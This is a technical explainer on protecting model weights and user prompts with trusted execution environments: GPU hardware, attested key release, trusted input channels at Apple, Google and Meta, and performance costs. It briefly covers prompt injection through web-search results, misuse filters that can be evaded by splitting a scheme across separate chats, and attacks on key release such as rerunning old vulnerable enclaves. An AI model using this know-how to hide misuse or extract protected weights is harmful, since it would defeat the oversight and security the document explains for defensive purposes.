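Eight H100s are also too few for the largest models. With 90% of their memory protected, they offer 576 GB. Llama-3.1 405B fits at one byte per parameter, but DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB does not, and Kimi K3 needs at least 1.4 TB. Models that don't fit have to run across several TEEs. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly, but Nvidia's release notes list that feature as incompatible with confidential mode, so data moving between TEEs has to go back through the virtual machine, which can encrypt it for the network.

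**Blackwell**, Nvidia's next GPU generation, encrypts NVLink. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the link has its own encryption hardware, which works at nearly full speed. The feature arrived after the chips did, and in August 2025 Nvidia's release notes still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user in the same thread later reported eight B200s working with NVLink encryption under a newer driver, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight B200s or B300s.

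Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its own memory depends on the model. According to the release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, which has separate memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts data on its way to those chips. The notes contain no such statement about the B200. Its memory is inside the package, as on the H100, so Nvidia probably relies on the fence alone for the B200 too.

Blackwell can also work without the bounce buffer if the processor supports the same standards, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. The virtual machine first checks the GPU's identity and firmware. Once it accepts the GPU, the processor lets the GPU read and write private pages directly, and hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe traffic. This avoids the software encryption and the extra copy, but the virtual machine has to trust the GPU with its private memory. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur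 still described this method as a future option, and the release notes listed only bounce-buffer modes.

Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs cannot form a single TEE because they use the company's Grace processors. In a comparison of Nvidia's processors, Aubrey, a marketing director at the company, marks confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. Without a TEE in the processor, the GPUs have no confidential virtual machine to join.

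Nvidia's Rubin generation, announced in January 2026, extends the boundary to a whole rack. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links between them. According to VentureBeat, every bus in the rack is encrypted, including NVLink. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, so a rack has about 20.7 TB, enough to hold Kimi K3's weights 14 times. A model that size could run in one TEE without its hidden states crossing an unencrypted link.

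Nvidia is less clear about the GPU's own memory. Its product page promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encrypting the memory or blocking outside access to it, as Hopper does. The press reports about encrypted buses don't resolve this, since it is unclear whether those buses include the wires between a GPU and the memory in its package.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
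|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's own memory | Fenced off, not encrypted | Encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000; not specified for the B200 | Protected, but Nvidia's product page does not specify how |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Largest TEE | One server with eight GPUs | One server with eight GPUs | One rack with 72 GPUs |

### Other makers' accelerators

Large developers often run the same model on chips from several makers, so its weights are only as safe as the least protected chip.

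*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a design from Huawei's researchers, needs no TEE in the processor. It modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that customers have to trust only the accelerator. The host passes the model and data to the accelerator in encrypted form. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator removes the host's access to the relevant memory, and it restores access only after encrypting the results. The host still sends the list of operations to run, so the accelerator checks the list first, because the host could otherwise add a command to copy the weights out.

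Dhar and colleagues argue that this is safer than Nvidia's approach, because a confidential virtual machine adds an operating system and a processor to what a customer has to trust, and researchers have repeatedly attacked processor TEEs. But their design is a prototype for one accelerator with 32 GB of memory. It ran out of memory on a model with 13 billion parameters once the input exceeded about 2,000 tokens. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need dozens of such accelerators, and the design would also have to protect the links between them.

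Less public information is available about AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *ASCEND-CC* compares 13 earlier systems, and none of them is a TEE that AMD, Google or Amazon built into its accelerators. The comparison dates from July 2024, so it does not cover later products. For AMD, it includes only Honeycomb, which takes the first approach, where a TEE on an AMD processor checks the programs sent to an ordinary accelerator. AMD's SEV-TIO provides the processor's half of a direct connection, but the accelerator must also support the standard. Dhar and colleagues think their design would work for TPUs, because TPUs also work through a list of tasks, but they did not build a TPU version.

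A customer who rents an H100 from a cloud company relies on Nvidia's signature to show that the cloud company has not tampered with the chip. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium, and the two companies also operate most of the data centres where customers use these chips. If the same company supplies the attestation key, the customer is relying on the operator to vouch for itself, and better hardware would not remove that problem.

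## How encrypted weights are released into protected memory

A TEE starts without the model weights, which have to reach it through storage and networks that the operator controls. The model owner therefore encrypts the weights and withholds the key until the machine has proved what it is running. In the earlier example, a hospital runs a developer's closed model on its own servers, so the hospital is the operator. Suppose the weights fill 1.4 TB.

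### What an attestation proves

The proof starts with *measurement*. Before a machine runs a piece of software, it computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes. In a *measured boot*, each component measures the next one before starting it, from the first firmware up to the program that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe systems that collect these hashes in a Trusted Platform Module, a standard security component. Software can add to its registers but cannot overwrite them:

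new value = H(old value, H(component))

H is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they started. If the hospital swapped in a bootloader that copies memory to disk, that bootloader's hash would enter the register before the bootloader ran, and no later code could restore the expected value.

The hardware signs the measurements with a private key that should never leave it. The chipmaker certifies the matching public key, so anyone who trusts the chipmaker can check the signature. Someone who stole the private key could sign false measurements, and no check by the recipient can rule this out.

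A program called the *verifier* then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software the model owner has approved. On a machine with an Nvidia GPU, it checks evidence from both the processor and the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects machines with unexpected firmware, disabled security features or a GPU in an unapproved state.

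A genuine attestation may still be out of date. The hospital could record one from an approved machine, install different software and present the recording. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once, and the hardware includes the nonce in what it signs. A recording contains an old nonce and fails the check.

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured, which for a virtual machine is usually its contents at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem this caused in the company's version of Kubernetes, software that distributes packaged programs called containers across many machines. Containers start after the virtual machine launches, so two different containers on one machine had the same attestation, and either could have fetched the other's keys. The company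 had to give each workload its own identity and tie that identity to the attestation.

### Wrapped keys

The developer encrypts the weights with a *data key*, usually called a DEK. It then encrypts, or *wraps*, the data key with a second key, the key-encryption key or KEK. The KEK stays in a *key service*, a system that stores keys and uses them on request. Write W for the weights, D for the data key and K for the key-encryption key, and E for encryption under the key in the subscript:

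| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| The hospital's storage | E_D(W), the encrypted weights, and E_K(D), the wrapped data key |
| The key service | K |

The data key D is 256 bits long, so the key service handles 32 bytes instead of 1.4 TB of weights. The developer can also replace the wrapping key K without re-encrypting the weights, by wrapping D again under a new key. Replacing K doesn't help if D has leaked, because D still decrypts the stored weights.

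In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights are unlocked as follows:

1. The hospital's server starts the enclave and copies E_D(W) and E_K(D) into it.
2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair. The private key stays in protected memory, and the hardware includes the public key, P, in the signed attestation.
3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the attestation and E_K(D). The hospital's programs relay the messages but cannot read them.
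4. The key service checks the attestation, unwraps D with K, encrypts it again with P and returns E_P(D).
5. The enclave recovers D with its private key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The signed statement has to include P. Otherwise, the hospital could forward a genuine attestation from an approved enclave with its own public key, and the key service would return a copy of D that the hospital could read.

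The hospital can keep the encrypted weights indefinitely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may store them until someone breaks into the key service, or until better codebreaking or a quantum computer can decrypt them. They also advise against protecting many copies of a model with the same key, partly because the weights can exceed the amount of data one key can safely encrypt.

### Who could defeat the key service

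This arrangement protects the weights only if the key service does not release D to anyone else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run that service.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud company's own key service, which may already support attestation checks. The model owner opens an account and writes a policy that allows only the approved enclave to decrypt the weights. But an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage and edit the policy to give himself access. As with disk encryption, the cloud company could also decrypt the weights itself, because it runs the key service. If it also operates the accelerators, the TEE no longer keeps the weights hidden from it.

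Running the key service on the owner's machine takes control over releasing the key away from the cloud company. The owner must then build a secure service, protect its connection to the enclave over an outside network, and check attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this a hard engineering problem with its own pitfalls. A disloyal employee of the owner or an intruder on the owner's machine could still release the key.

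The key service can also run inside the TEE, where it generates the key and never exports it. Neither the operator nor the owner's staff can then take the key without breaking the TEE or finding a bug in the service. Some virtual-machine TEEs, however, would lose the key in a restart because they have no lasting storage of their own and can't recreate the same secret random numbers. On these, the service has to run without interruption and keep its key in encrypted memory.

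| Location of the key service | Who could obtain the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's cloud | The operator, or anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account | Only software enforces the policy |
| The owner's machine | The owner's staff, or an intruder on that machine | Building the service and checking attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | Someone who can break the TEE or exploit a bug in the service | Keeping the key across restarts |

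Wherever the service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

### RAND's two highest security levels

SL4 and SL5, the top two levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American research organisation RAND (2024), are meant to withstand state-backed attackers. SL4 calls for confidential computing "when available", under three conditions:

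- The TEE resists physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE encrypts the weights, and the TEE is the only place that stores this key.
- The TEE runs only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and this code outputs nothing but the model's responses.

The condition on keys effectively rules out a key service in the operator's cloud or on the owner's machine. GPUs could not meet the condition on physical attacks when RAND wrote the report, and anyone who follows Nvidia's own design still cannot meet it, because Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from the design's scope.

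In addition to the TEE, RAND's SL4 includes a hardware limit on how much data can leave the protected installation, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. For 1.4 TB of weights, this is 70 GB a year, or about 2.2 KB per second. At four bytes per token, the installation could send its users about 550 tokens per second in total, which would severely restrict a busy commercial service. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

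At SL5, the owner can keep the weights on a completely isolated network, from which at most 50 GB may leave each month. Copying out 1.4 TB at that rate would take 28 months. For models in production, RAND instead proposes a device modelled on the *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant machine that certificate authorities use to guard their most important keys. The device would hold both the weights and their keys. It would support inference and limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no function for outputting the weights. Nobody could recover a lost key, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in.

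RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 impossible at the time. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but they disagreed about how much the top levels require. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

A revision in June 2024 left these requirements unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest level into a standard for AI data centres. RAND has also extended its levels to algorithmic insights, the design know-how behind a model. Releasing keys selectively does little to protect these insights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

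### The program that receives the key

Once the enclave has the data key, encryption no longer limits what the program inside can do with the weights. Attestation cannot show that the program is safe, just as it cannot for Nvidia's firmware. An approved program with a function for exporting weights can still use it.

Someone therefore has to read the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loading program that works with many models and contains no secrets, since anyone who has a copy can reverse-engineer it. The owner can show the source code to others without giving away the model. If only the model owner and the service provider see the code, the data owner has to trust them. Making it open source lets all three check it. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere intends to open-source the software behind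 its Model Vault service, so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data.

Reading the loading program's source code is not enough to trust it, because machines run the compiled version. If the developer compiles the program, the hospital cannot tell whether the developer added a function that copies patient records. If the hospital compiles it, the developer has the same worry about the weights. In either case, an intruder on the build machine could add such a function without the hospital or the developer knowing.

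With a *reproducible build*, the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit, so the developer and the hospital can each build the program, compare results, and know which measurement to expect in the attestation. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into an enclave image, and a single timestamp in the output is enough to make the files differ. Where this isn't feasible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or adopting a ready-made program that a third party has checked.

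Matching builds can still contain the same flaw if both parties use the same faulty library or compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that build tools for SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. The key service must also refuse enclaves in debug mode, because an operator can inspect them.

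### Why old versions must lose access

Suppose the auditors miss a flaw in version 1 of the loading program, and the developer fixes it in version 2. Version 1 still has a valid measurement and runs on genuine hardware. The hospital could start it again, receive the key in the normal way and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. To prevent it, the developer has to remove version 1 from the key service's list of approved measurements.

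In Nvidia's design, a change to the operating system's kernel, a driver or the inference software alters the measurements, and Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires someone to approve the new values before the production keys are released again. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* also tells staff to "preserve rollback values" when they update the image so that they can return to the previous version, which is sensible if the update breaks something. After a security fix, however, an attacker could run the old, vulnerable version to obtain the keys, so the key service must stop accepting the old values even if staff keep them on file.

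Removing a version from the list prevents only future key releases. An enclave that is already running keeps its key in memory. An attacker who has extracted the data key and kept a copy of the old encrypted file can still decrypt the weights, even after they are re-encrypted with a new key.

### Closed models on customers' machines

Nvidia has published a reference architecture for cases like the hospital's. Nvidia presents it as an alternative to accessing a model over the internet, which protects the provider's model but not the customer's data, and to running open weights on the customer's machines, which does the reverse. The model provider builds and signs a confidential virtual machine image, encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the key. The customer launches the image on its own hardware.

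Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a version built with the security company Fortanix, whose software checks the attestations and holds the keys. Nvidia and its partners validated it on Dell servers with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs each. Together, the GPUs in one server have about 760 GiB of memory, enough for DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights but not for Kimi K3. According to Nvidia's product page, Dell and SpaceXAI already use its technology to protect weights on customers' premises, as does the speech-recognition company Deepgram with Fortanix.

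The model provider sets the policy for releasing the keys, but Nvidia's workflow places them in an on-premises key service, and the customer controls the infrastructure. If the hospital administers that service and only software enforces the policy, the hospital could override it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see the same weakness in the operator's cloud. Nvidia's threat model does not cover a compromised key-release administrator, so the developer and the hospital have to agree on who administers key release.

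The hospital also takes a risk, because Nvidia's design does not protect it from a malicious image, flawed inference code or an application that logs prompts. The provider keeps exclusive control of the source code. The hospital can decide where outputs go and what the application may log, but it cannot inspect the program that reads its patients' records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to inspect such a program.

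In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the *Weight Custody Manifest*, an open specification for such agreements that has not yet reached version 1.0. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes how it works. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The company that built the model and the custodian who runs the key service sign it. The key service must be set in advance to accept a particular manifest, or a requester could present another validly signed one with looser conditions.

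The key release resembles the five steps above, with a single-use challenge as the nonce. The manifest adds an expiry date. The enclave must renew its authorization regularly or stop serving and wipe the key. This limits how long an outdated enclave can keep running, but only if the software inside erases the key. Siddique concedes that changing a status in a Python program does not prove that the memory is empty.

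OPAQUE's public demonstration simulates this process without protected hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the key service and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the program released the key for the approved measurement and withheld it for an altered one. The accompanying 91 tests also pass, but they use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. These results show that the decision logic works, but they don't test whether a real chip would keep the key secret.

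OPAQUE says that it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. Pogorelec notes that even on real hardware, a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

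## How a prompt reaches the model without the operator reading it

Protected memory hides a prompt only after the prompt reaches it. If the encrypted connection ends at one of the operator's programs outside the TEE, the operator can read the lawyer's contract before the TEE receives it. This is the case in the simplest arrangement described earlier.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the TEE can decrypt the contract and the provider's programs forward data they cannot read. They point out that encrypting the contract again just for the last step into the TEE would achieve nothing, because the provider would already have the text.

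A connection that ends outside the TEE can leak prompts even if nobody intends to read them. Large services use *load balancers*, programs that spread incoming requests over many servers, and some decrypt the requests they forward. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, such a load balancer could end up logging thousands of users' requests while engineers are troubleshooting.

### The trusted input channel

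A *trusted input channel* is an encrypted path for prompts and replies that ends inside an attested TEE and nowhere before it. For the lawyer, it works like this:

1. The lawyer's computer asks the enclave for an attestation and sends a nonce.
2. As in key release, the enclave generates a key pair, and the hardware signs a statement that contains the measurements, the nonce and the public key.
3. The lawyer's computer checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with those of software it trusts. If anything fails to match, it sends nothing.
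4. The computer uses the enclave's public key to agree on a session key, encrypts the contract with it and sends the result. The operator's programs carry the ciphertext to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the contract, runs the model and encrypts the reply with the session key. Only the lawyer's computer can decrypt it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which a key service checks the enclave. The lawyer's computer encrypts the contract through this service, which lets only an approved enclave decrypt it. The lawyer then has to trust whoever runs the service.

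### Why the key must be in the attestation

As in key release, the operator could try passing on a genuine attestation with its own public key in place of the enclave's. If the signed attestation did not cover the key, the lawyer's computer would encrypt the contract with the operator's key. The operator could then read the contract, encrypt it again for the real enclave and send it on. The reply would come back the same way, so neither the lawyer nor the enclave would detect the interception.

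Including the public key, or a hash of it, in the signed statement prevents the operator from substituting a different key. Changing the key would invalidate the signature, and the approved program submits only its own key for signing.

The nonce matters as much as the key, because with a nonce, stealing a TEE's keys exposes only a single session. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports on an audit by the security company Trail of Bits of Private Processing, the service with which Meta runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. It says that the version examined before launch had no nonce in its attestations. After extracting the keys from one TEE once, an attacker could have reused them with the matching attestation to run a fake server anywhere, and WhatsApp would have accepted it indefinitely.

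Meta fixed this by including in the attestation a random number that the user's device sends whenever it opens a connection. Trail of Bits recommends that designers go further and have the hardware sign a value computed from the whole opening exchange, which ties the attestation to that one connection.

### A measured example from Stanford

In 2025, Biderman, Narayan and Ré of Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory built such a channel to find out how much it slows a chat. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, they assume that the cloud provider and the data-centre operator are both hostile. They trust the user's own computer, Nvidia and AMD, including both companies' firmware. Their server combines an H100 with an AMD processor that runs a confidential virtual machine.

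The user's computer generates a new key pair and derives a shared secret with the enclave on the processor. It then requests attestations from the processor and the GPU, and compares the virtual machine's measurement with a published value. After that, both sides encrypt and sign every message, and number it so that nobody can resend an old one. The enclave decrypts the prompt, has the GPU process it and encrypts the reply. Because each session has its own key, someone who later steals a long-term key cannot decrypt earlier conversations.

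Checking the attestations took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, partly because it involved contacting attestation services at Microsoft's Azure cloud and at Nvidia. Encrypting and decrypting messages added only milliseconds. Over a chat of 20 messages, the initial delay averages 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per message. It would be much more noticeable in a service that answers one short question at a time, but designers can have some of the work done before the user connects. Meta, for example, fetches Nvidia's reference values in advance and has the virtual machine check its GPU at startup.

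The TEE itself also slowed the model. Across batch sizes, the server handled an average of 22% fewer queries per second with a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 0.3% fewer with a 32-billion-parameter one.

The prototype shows that the delay is tolerable, but not that the channel is secure. Nobody has audited the code. The prototype ran on Azure virtual machines with closed-source components, so its users still had to trust Microsoft, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge. They describe an attestation tied to the user's computer but don't say whether it also contains the enclave's half of the key exchange. If it doesn't, the operator could try to substitute its own key.

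### Who decrypts the prompt at Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Google and Meta have built trusted input channels into consumer products. Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Google uses Private AI Compute for Pixel phone features, including, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*, summaries of voice recordings. Meta uses Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages, suggest replies and, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, run WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. In the original version of each service, the company that promised not to read prompts also ran the servers.

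**Apple** has the user's device check the servers before sending a request. The device confirms that they have valid certificates and that their measurements match software in a public log, then encrypts the request for those specific servers. Load balancers never get the decryption key. The device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so an attacker who takes over one server can decrypt only a small share of all requests.

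However, Apple designs the chips and oversees the process that certifies each server. Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that this limits the guarantees to users, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple has an outside observer monitor how it inspects new servers, and it has since commissioned an independent audit of its controls over provisioning them. These checks make secret misuse harder, but users still rely on Apple's signature.

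The service's extension to Google's data centres in 2026 partly answers the objection. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers use Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Google operates the machines, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

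Meta relies on AMD to vouch for its processors. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes a session between the user's phone and an *orchestrator*, a program in a confidential virtual machine that passes requests to the models. The server's certificate includes an AMD-signed attestation with the nonce and a hash of the public key. WhatsApp checks the attestation against an AMD root key built into the app. The orchestrator then runs the same kind of check on the machines that hold the models before it forwards anything.

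**Google** does more of the checking on its own side. The phone connects to a frontend program in an AMD confidential virtual machine, which forwards the request through other enclaves to Google's TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, describes how the phone verifies that the frontend is genuine. The phone's software contains a long-lived public key. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it on behalf of a frontend only if that frontend has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all programs in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the attestation.

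Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator. But Google could still expose users' data if it decided to "as a whole organization", for instance by having Borg Prime issue a token to altered software. They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the chip. Google could do that, but issuing a false token is far easier. If the phone itself checked AMD's signature and a public list of approved software, as WhatsApp does, a false token alone would not get an altered frontend accepted.

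### Hiding who sent the prompt

All three companies also hide the sender's identity from their own servers, in case a determined attacker breaks into one TEE. An attacker who could tell which requests came from a particular journalist could direct those requests to the compromised machine. Without that information, the attacker would have to compromise much of the system to be likely to catch the journalist's prompts, and would probably be discovered.

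The companies use *relays* run by other firms. Apple and Meta use a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. As Cloudflare explains, the user's device encrypts its request with a gateway's public key and sends it to the relay, which forwards it to the gateway. The relay can read the user's internet address but not the request. The gateway can remove this encryption, but it sees only the relay's address. At Meta, the request is also encrypted a second time, and only the TEE can decrypt that inner layer.

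A service also has to check that a request comes from a legitimate user, ideally without identifying them. Apple uses *blind signatures* for this. The service signs a token without seeing it, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. When the token comes back with a request, the service can verify the signature but cannot trace the token to a user. Google and Meta use similar anonymous tokens.

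The relay helps only if its operator does not cooperate with the service. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Fastly and Cloudflare run Apple's relays, and that either company could help Apple identify a user and steer that user's requests to a compromised server. Meta's relay also belongs to Fastly, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

A service could also undo the anonymity by giving one user a different public key from everyone else, which would let it recognise that user's requests. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two findings of this kind. According to Meta's white paper, Fastly distributes the keys to all users. This is meant to stop Meta from singling anyone out, but users must then trust Fastly in a second role. For some features, WhatsApp uses the relay only while choosing a server and then connects more directly,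 so Meta may see the user's address. Meta relies on random server selection and limits on retries to prevent targeting in those cases.

### What outsiders can check

As with the program that decrypts the weights, an attestation is only useful to users if someone has examined the software it identifies.

Apple publishes the software image of every production version within 90 days, along with tools that simulate a server on a Mac. Its log is built so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Meta records hashes of its software in a log that Cloudflare signs. Meta says this log lacks the tree structure that would make tampering evident, so users depend on Cloudflare to keep it complete. Meta releases the programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) private.

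Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises less for the system's first version. Google publishes hashes of its server programs and lets selected auditors read the source code. A researcher who already has a program can use the hash to confirm that it is the one on the list, but can't learn from the hash alone what the program does. As of November 2025, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

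| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt the prompt | Servers that the user's device has checked | Enclaves and TPUs that Google's internal services have checked | Confidential virtual machines, the first of which the user's phone has checked |
| How the service hides the sender | Relay and blind signatures | Relay and anonymous tokens | Relay and anonymous tokens, but some features reveal the internet address |
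| What outsiders can inspect | All production software images | Hashes; source code for selected auditors | Programs, for eligible researchers |

An outside review by Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's service, eight of them high-severity. In two cases, the machine loaded configuration data that the attestation did not cover. A malicious insider could have used that data to access messages while the attestation still looked valid. Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly before launch. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and published its reasons.

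In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported a flaw in the program that sets up Private Cloud Compute servers. On Apple's simulated server, the researcher redirected the *telemetry*, the data a server sends out about its own operation, to an outside machine. Apple registered the flaw as CVE-2026-20685 and paid $150,000 for the report.

### How prompts leave a sound channel

A prompt can leak even if the channel works perfectly, because the software at either end can copy it elsewhere. For example, Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp could log sensitive data about AI requests on the user's phone.

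**Logs** are the most common risk on the server. Engineers need error messages to keep a service running, but these may quote the input that caused the error. Apple's servers therefore have no general logging system and can send out only specific, audited measurements. Meta runs a filter inside the virtual machine that releases only messages matching an approved pattern. The hardware measures the filter, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the attestation. Log messages can leave unfiltered during startup, until the machine creates the key for user connections.

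A *crash dump*, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, can contain whole prompts. Google blocks all outgoing data by default, with specific exceptions. According to Anderson and colleagues, Google removes user data from crash dumps as far as possible, and no employee can open them alone.

**Caches** can outlast the reply by days, as DeepSeek's KV caches do. Meta has turned such lasting caches off. The phone resends the whole conversation with every new message, and the model has to process all of it from the beginning. This would protect the lawyer's privacy, but the model would have to process the contract's 10,000 tokens again for every follow-up question.

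**Retrieval and tool calls** send information out by design. Many assistants look up documents or use outside programs, often through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list these connections, along with prompt caches, among the paths that a designer has to protect. A search query can reveal what the prompt was about, even if the search system never receives the prompt.

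Meta's white paper discloses that when a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows five per prompt. Users can see the queries and turn web search off. Five queries can still carry 500 of the contract's 40,000 characters, which is enough for the names of both parties and the price.

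Those queries also allow *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the model in text it will read. The white paper's section on web search gives this risk as one reason for limiting the number of queries. Its threat table, however, dismisses the risk on the grounds that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. That is not true when web search is on.

An **intermediary** can also be the weak point. The company OpenGradient offers access to other companies' models through a relay and an attested TEE. But OpenGradient's *Privacy by design* explains that the TEE decrypts the request and forwards it to the model's provider, which sees the content without knowing who sent it. That would protect the lawyer poorly, since the contract itself names the client.

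### Monitoring for misuse

Model providers often want to see prompts to catch people who use a model for fraud or other harm. A trusted input channel makes seeing the prompts impossible by design. Usage logs like those Anthropic may now keep for its Fable model could not exist in readable form outside the TEE.

Google and Meta have moved part of the monitoring inside the protected environment. At Google, a separate group of enclaves checks each reply against the company's policies and for copyrighted text before sending it to the user. Meta's service also has models that classify text, and NCC Group (2025) reviewed one that checks the model's output. To avoid learning the results, Meta hides even the amount of traffic between the orchestrator and the classifiers, because a change in size could reveal that a classifier had flagged something. The reports that WhatsApp users can export include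 hashes of these classifiers, so researchers could check whether Meta had used a different one for a particular user.

The anonymous tokens limit how often someone can use the service, which makes large-scale abuse harder. Google can also collect statistics from services built on Private AI Compute. Software in a TEE processes the individual records and releases only totals, with safeguards against identifying anyone. Google might learn from these totals that a kind of misuse is becoming more common, but not who is responsible.

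A filter inside the TEE can block a reply, but the company cannot read the conversation, judge whether the filter was right or close the account. The filter also has trouble detecting harm spread over many requests. Meta's orchestrator treats each request independently and keeps nothing afterwards, so if someone divides a fraudulent scheme into separate, innocent-looking chats, each chat contains little evidence for the filter to detect. A provider could let the TEE remember past requests or report serious cases to staff, but either change would weaken the promise that prompts disappear after the reply and that nobody else can read them.

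## What protecting everything costs, and where it is offered

Selective protection avoids the slowdown from shielding the whole workload, so its value depends on how large that slowdown is. In measurements on Nvidia's GPUs, a language model running entirely inside a TEE loses anywhere from under 1% to more than half of its speed. Most of this variation comes from differences in serving software and server load, because protection slows communication with the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's own calculations.

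### Where the time goes

A GPU in confidential mode calculates at almost full speed because the weights and hidden states are in plaintext inside its protected region. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of the unprotected speed on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. A test that mostly read and wrote the GPU's memory lost 9%, which they still count as near parity. Both work at Phala, which sells confidential computing.

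The delays arise between the processor and the GPU. The processor directs the GPU by launching small programs on it, often hundreds of times for each new token, and confidential mode slows every launch. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 3.45 microseconds per launch on an unprotected B200 and 15.7 microseconds on a protected one. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing.

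They then wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 launches. When the processor sent the launches one by one, the step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. The extra 12 microseconds per launch account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added, so protection probably delays each launch more in a realistic sequence than in isolation. When they instead recorded the whole sequence as a *CUDA graph*, which the GPU replays on a single command, the difference shrank to 4%.

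Copying data is the other source of delay. The driver encrypts everything in software and passes it through the bounce buffer, which cut the transfer rate to a B300 from 55.48 to 11.26 GB per second in Yin and Wang's test. Confidential mode also makes the processor wait for copies that would normally run in the background.

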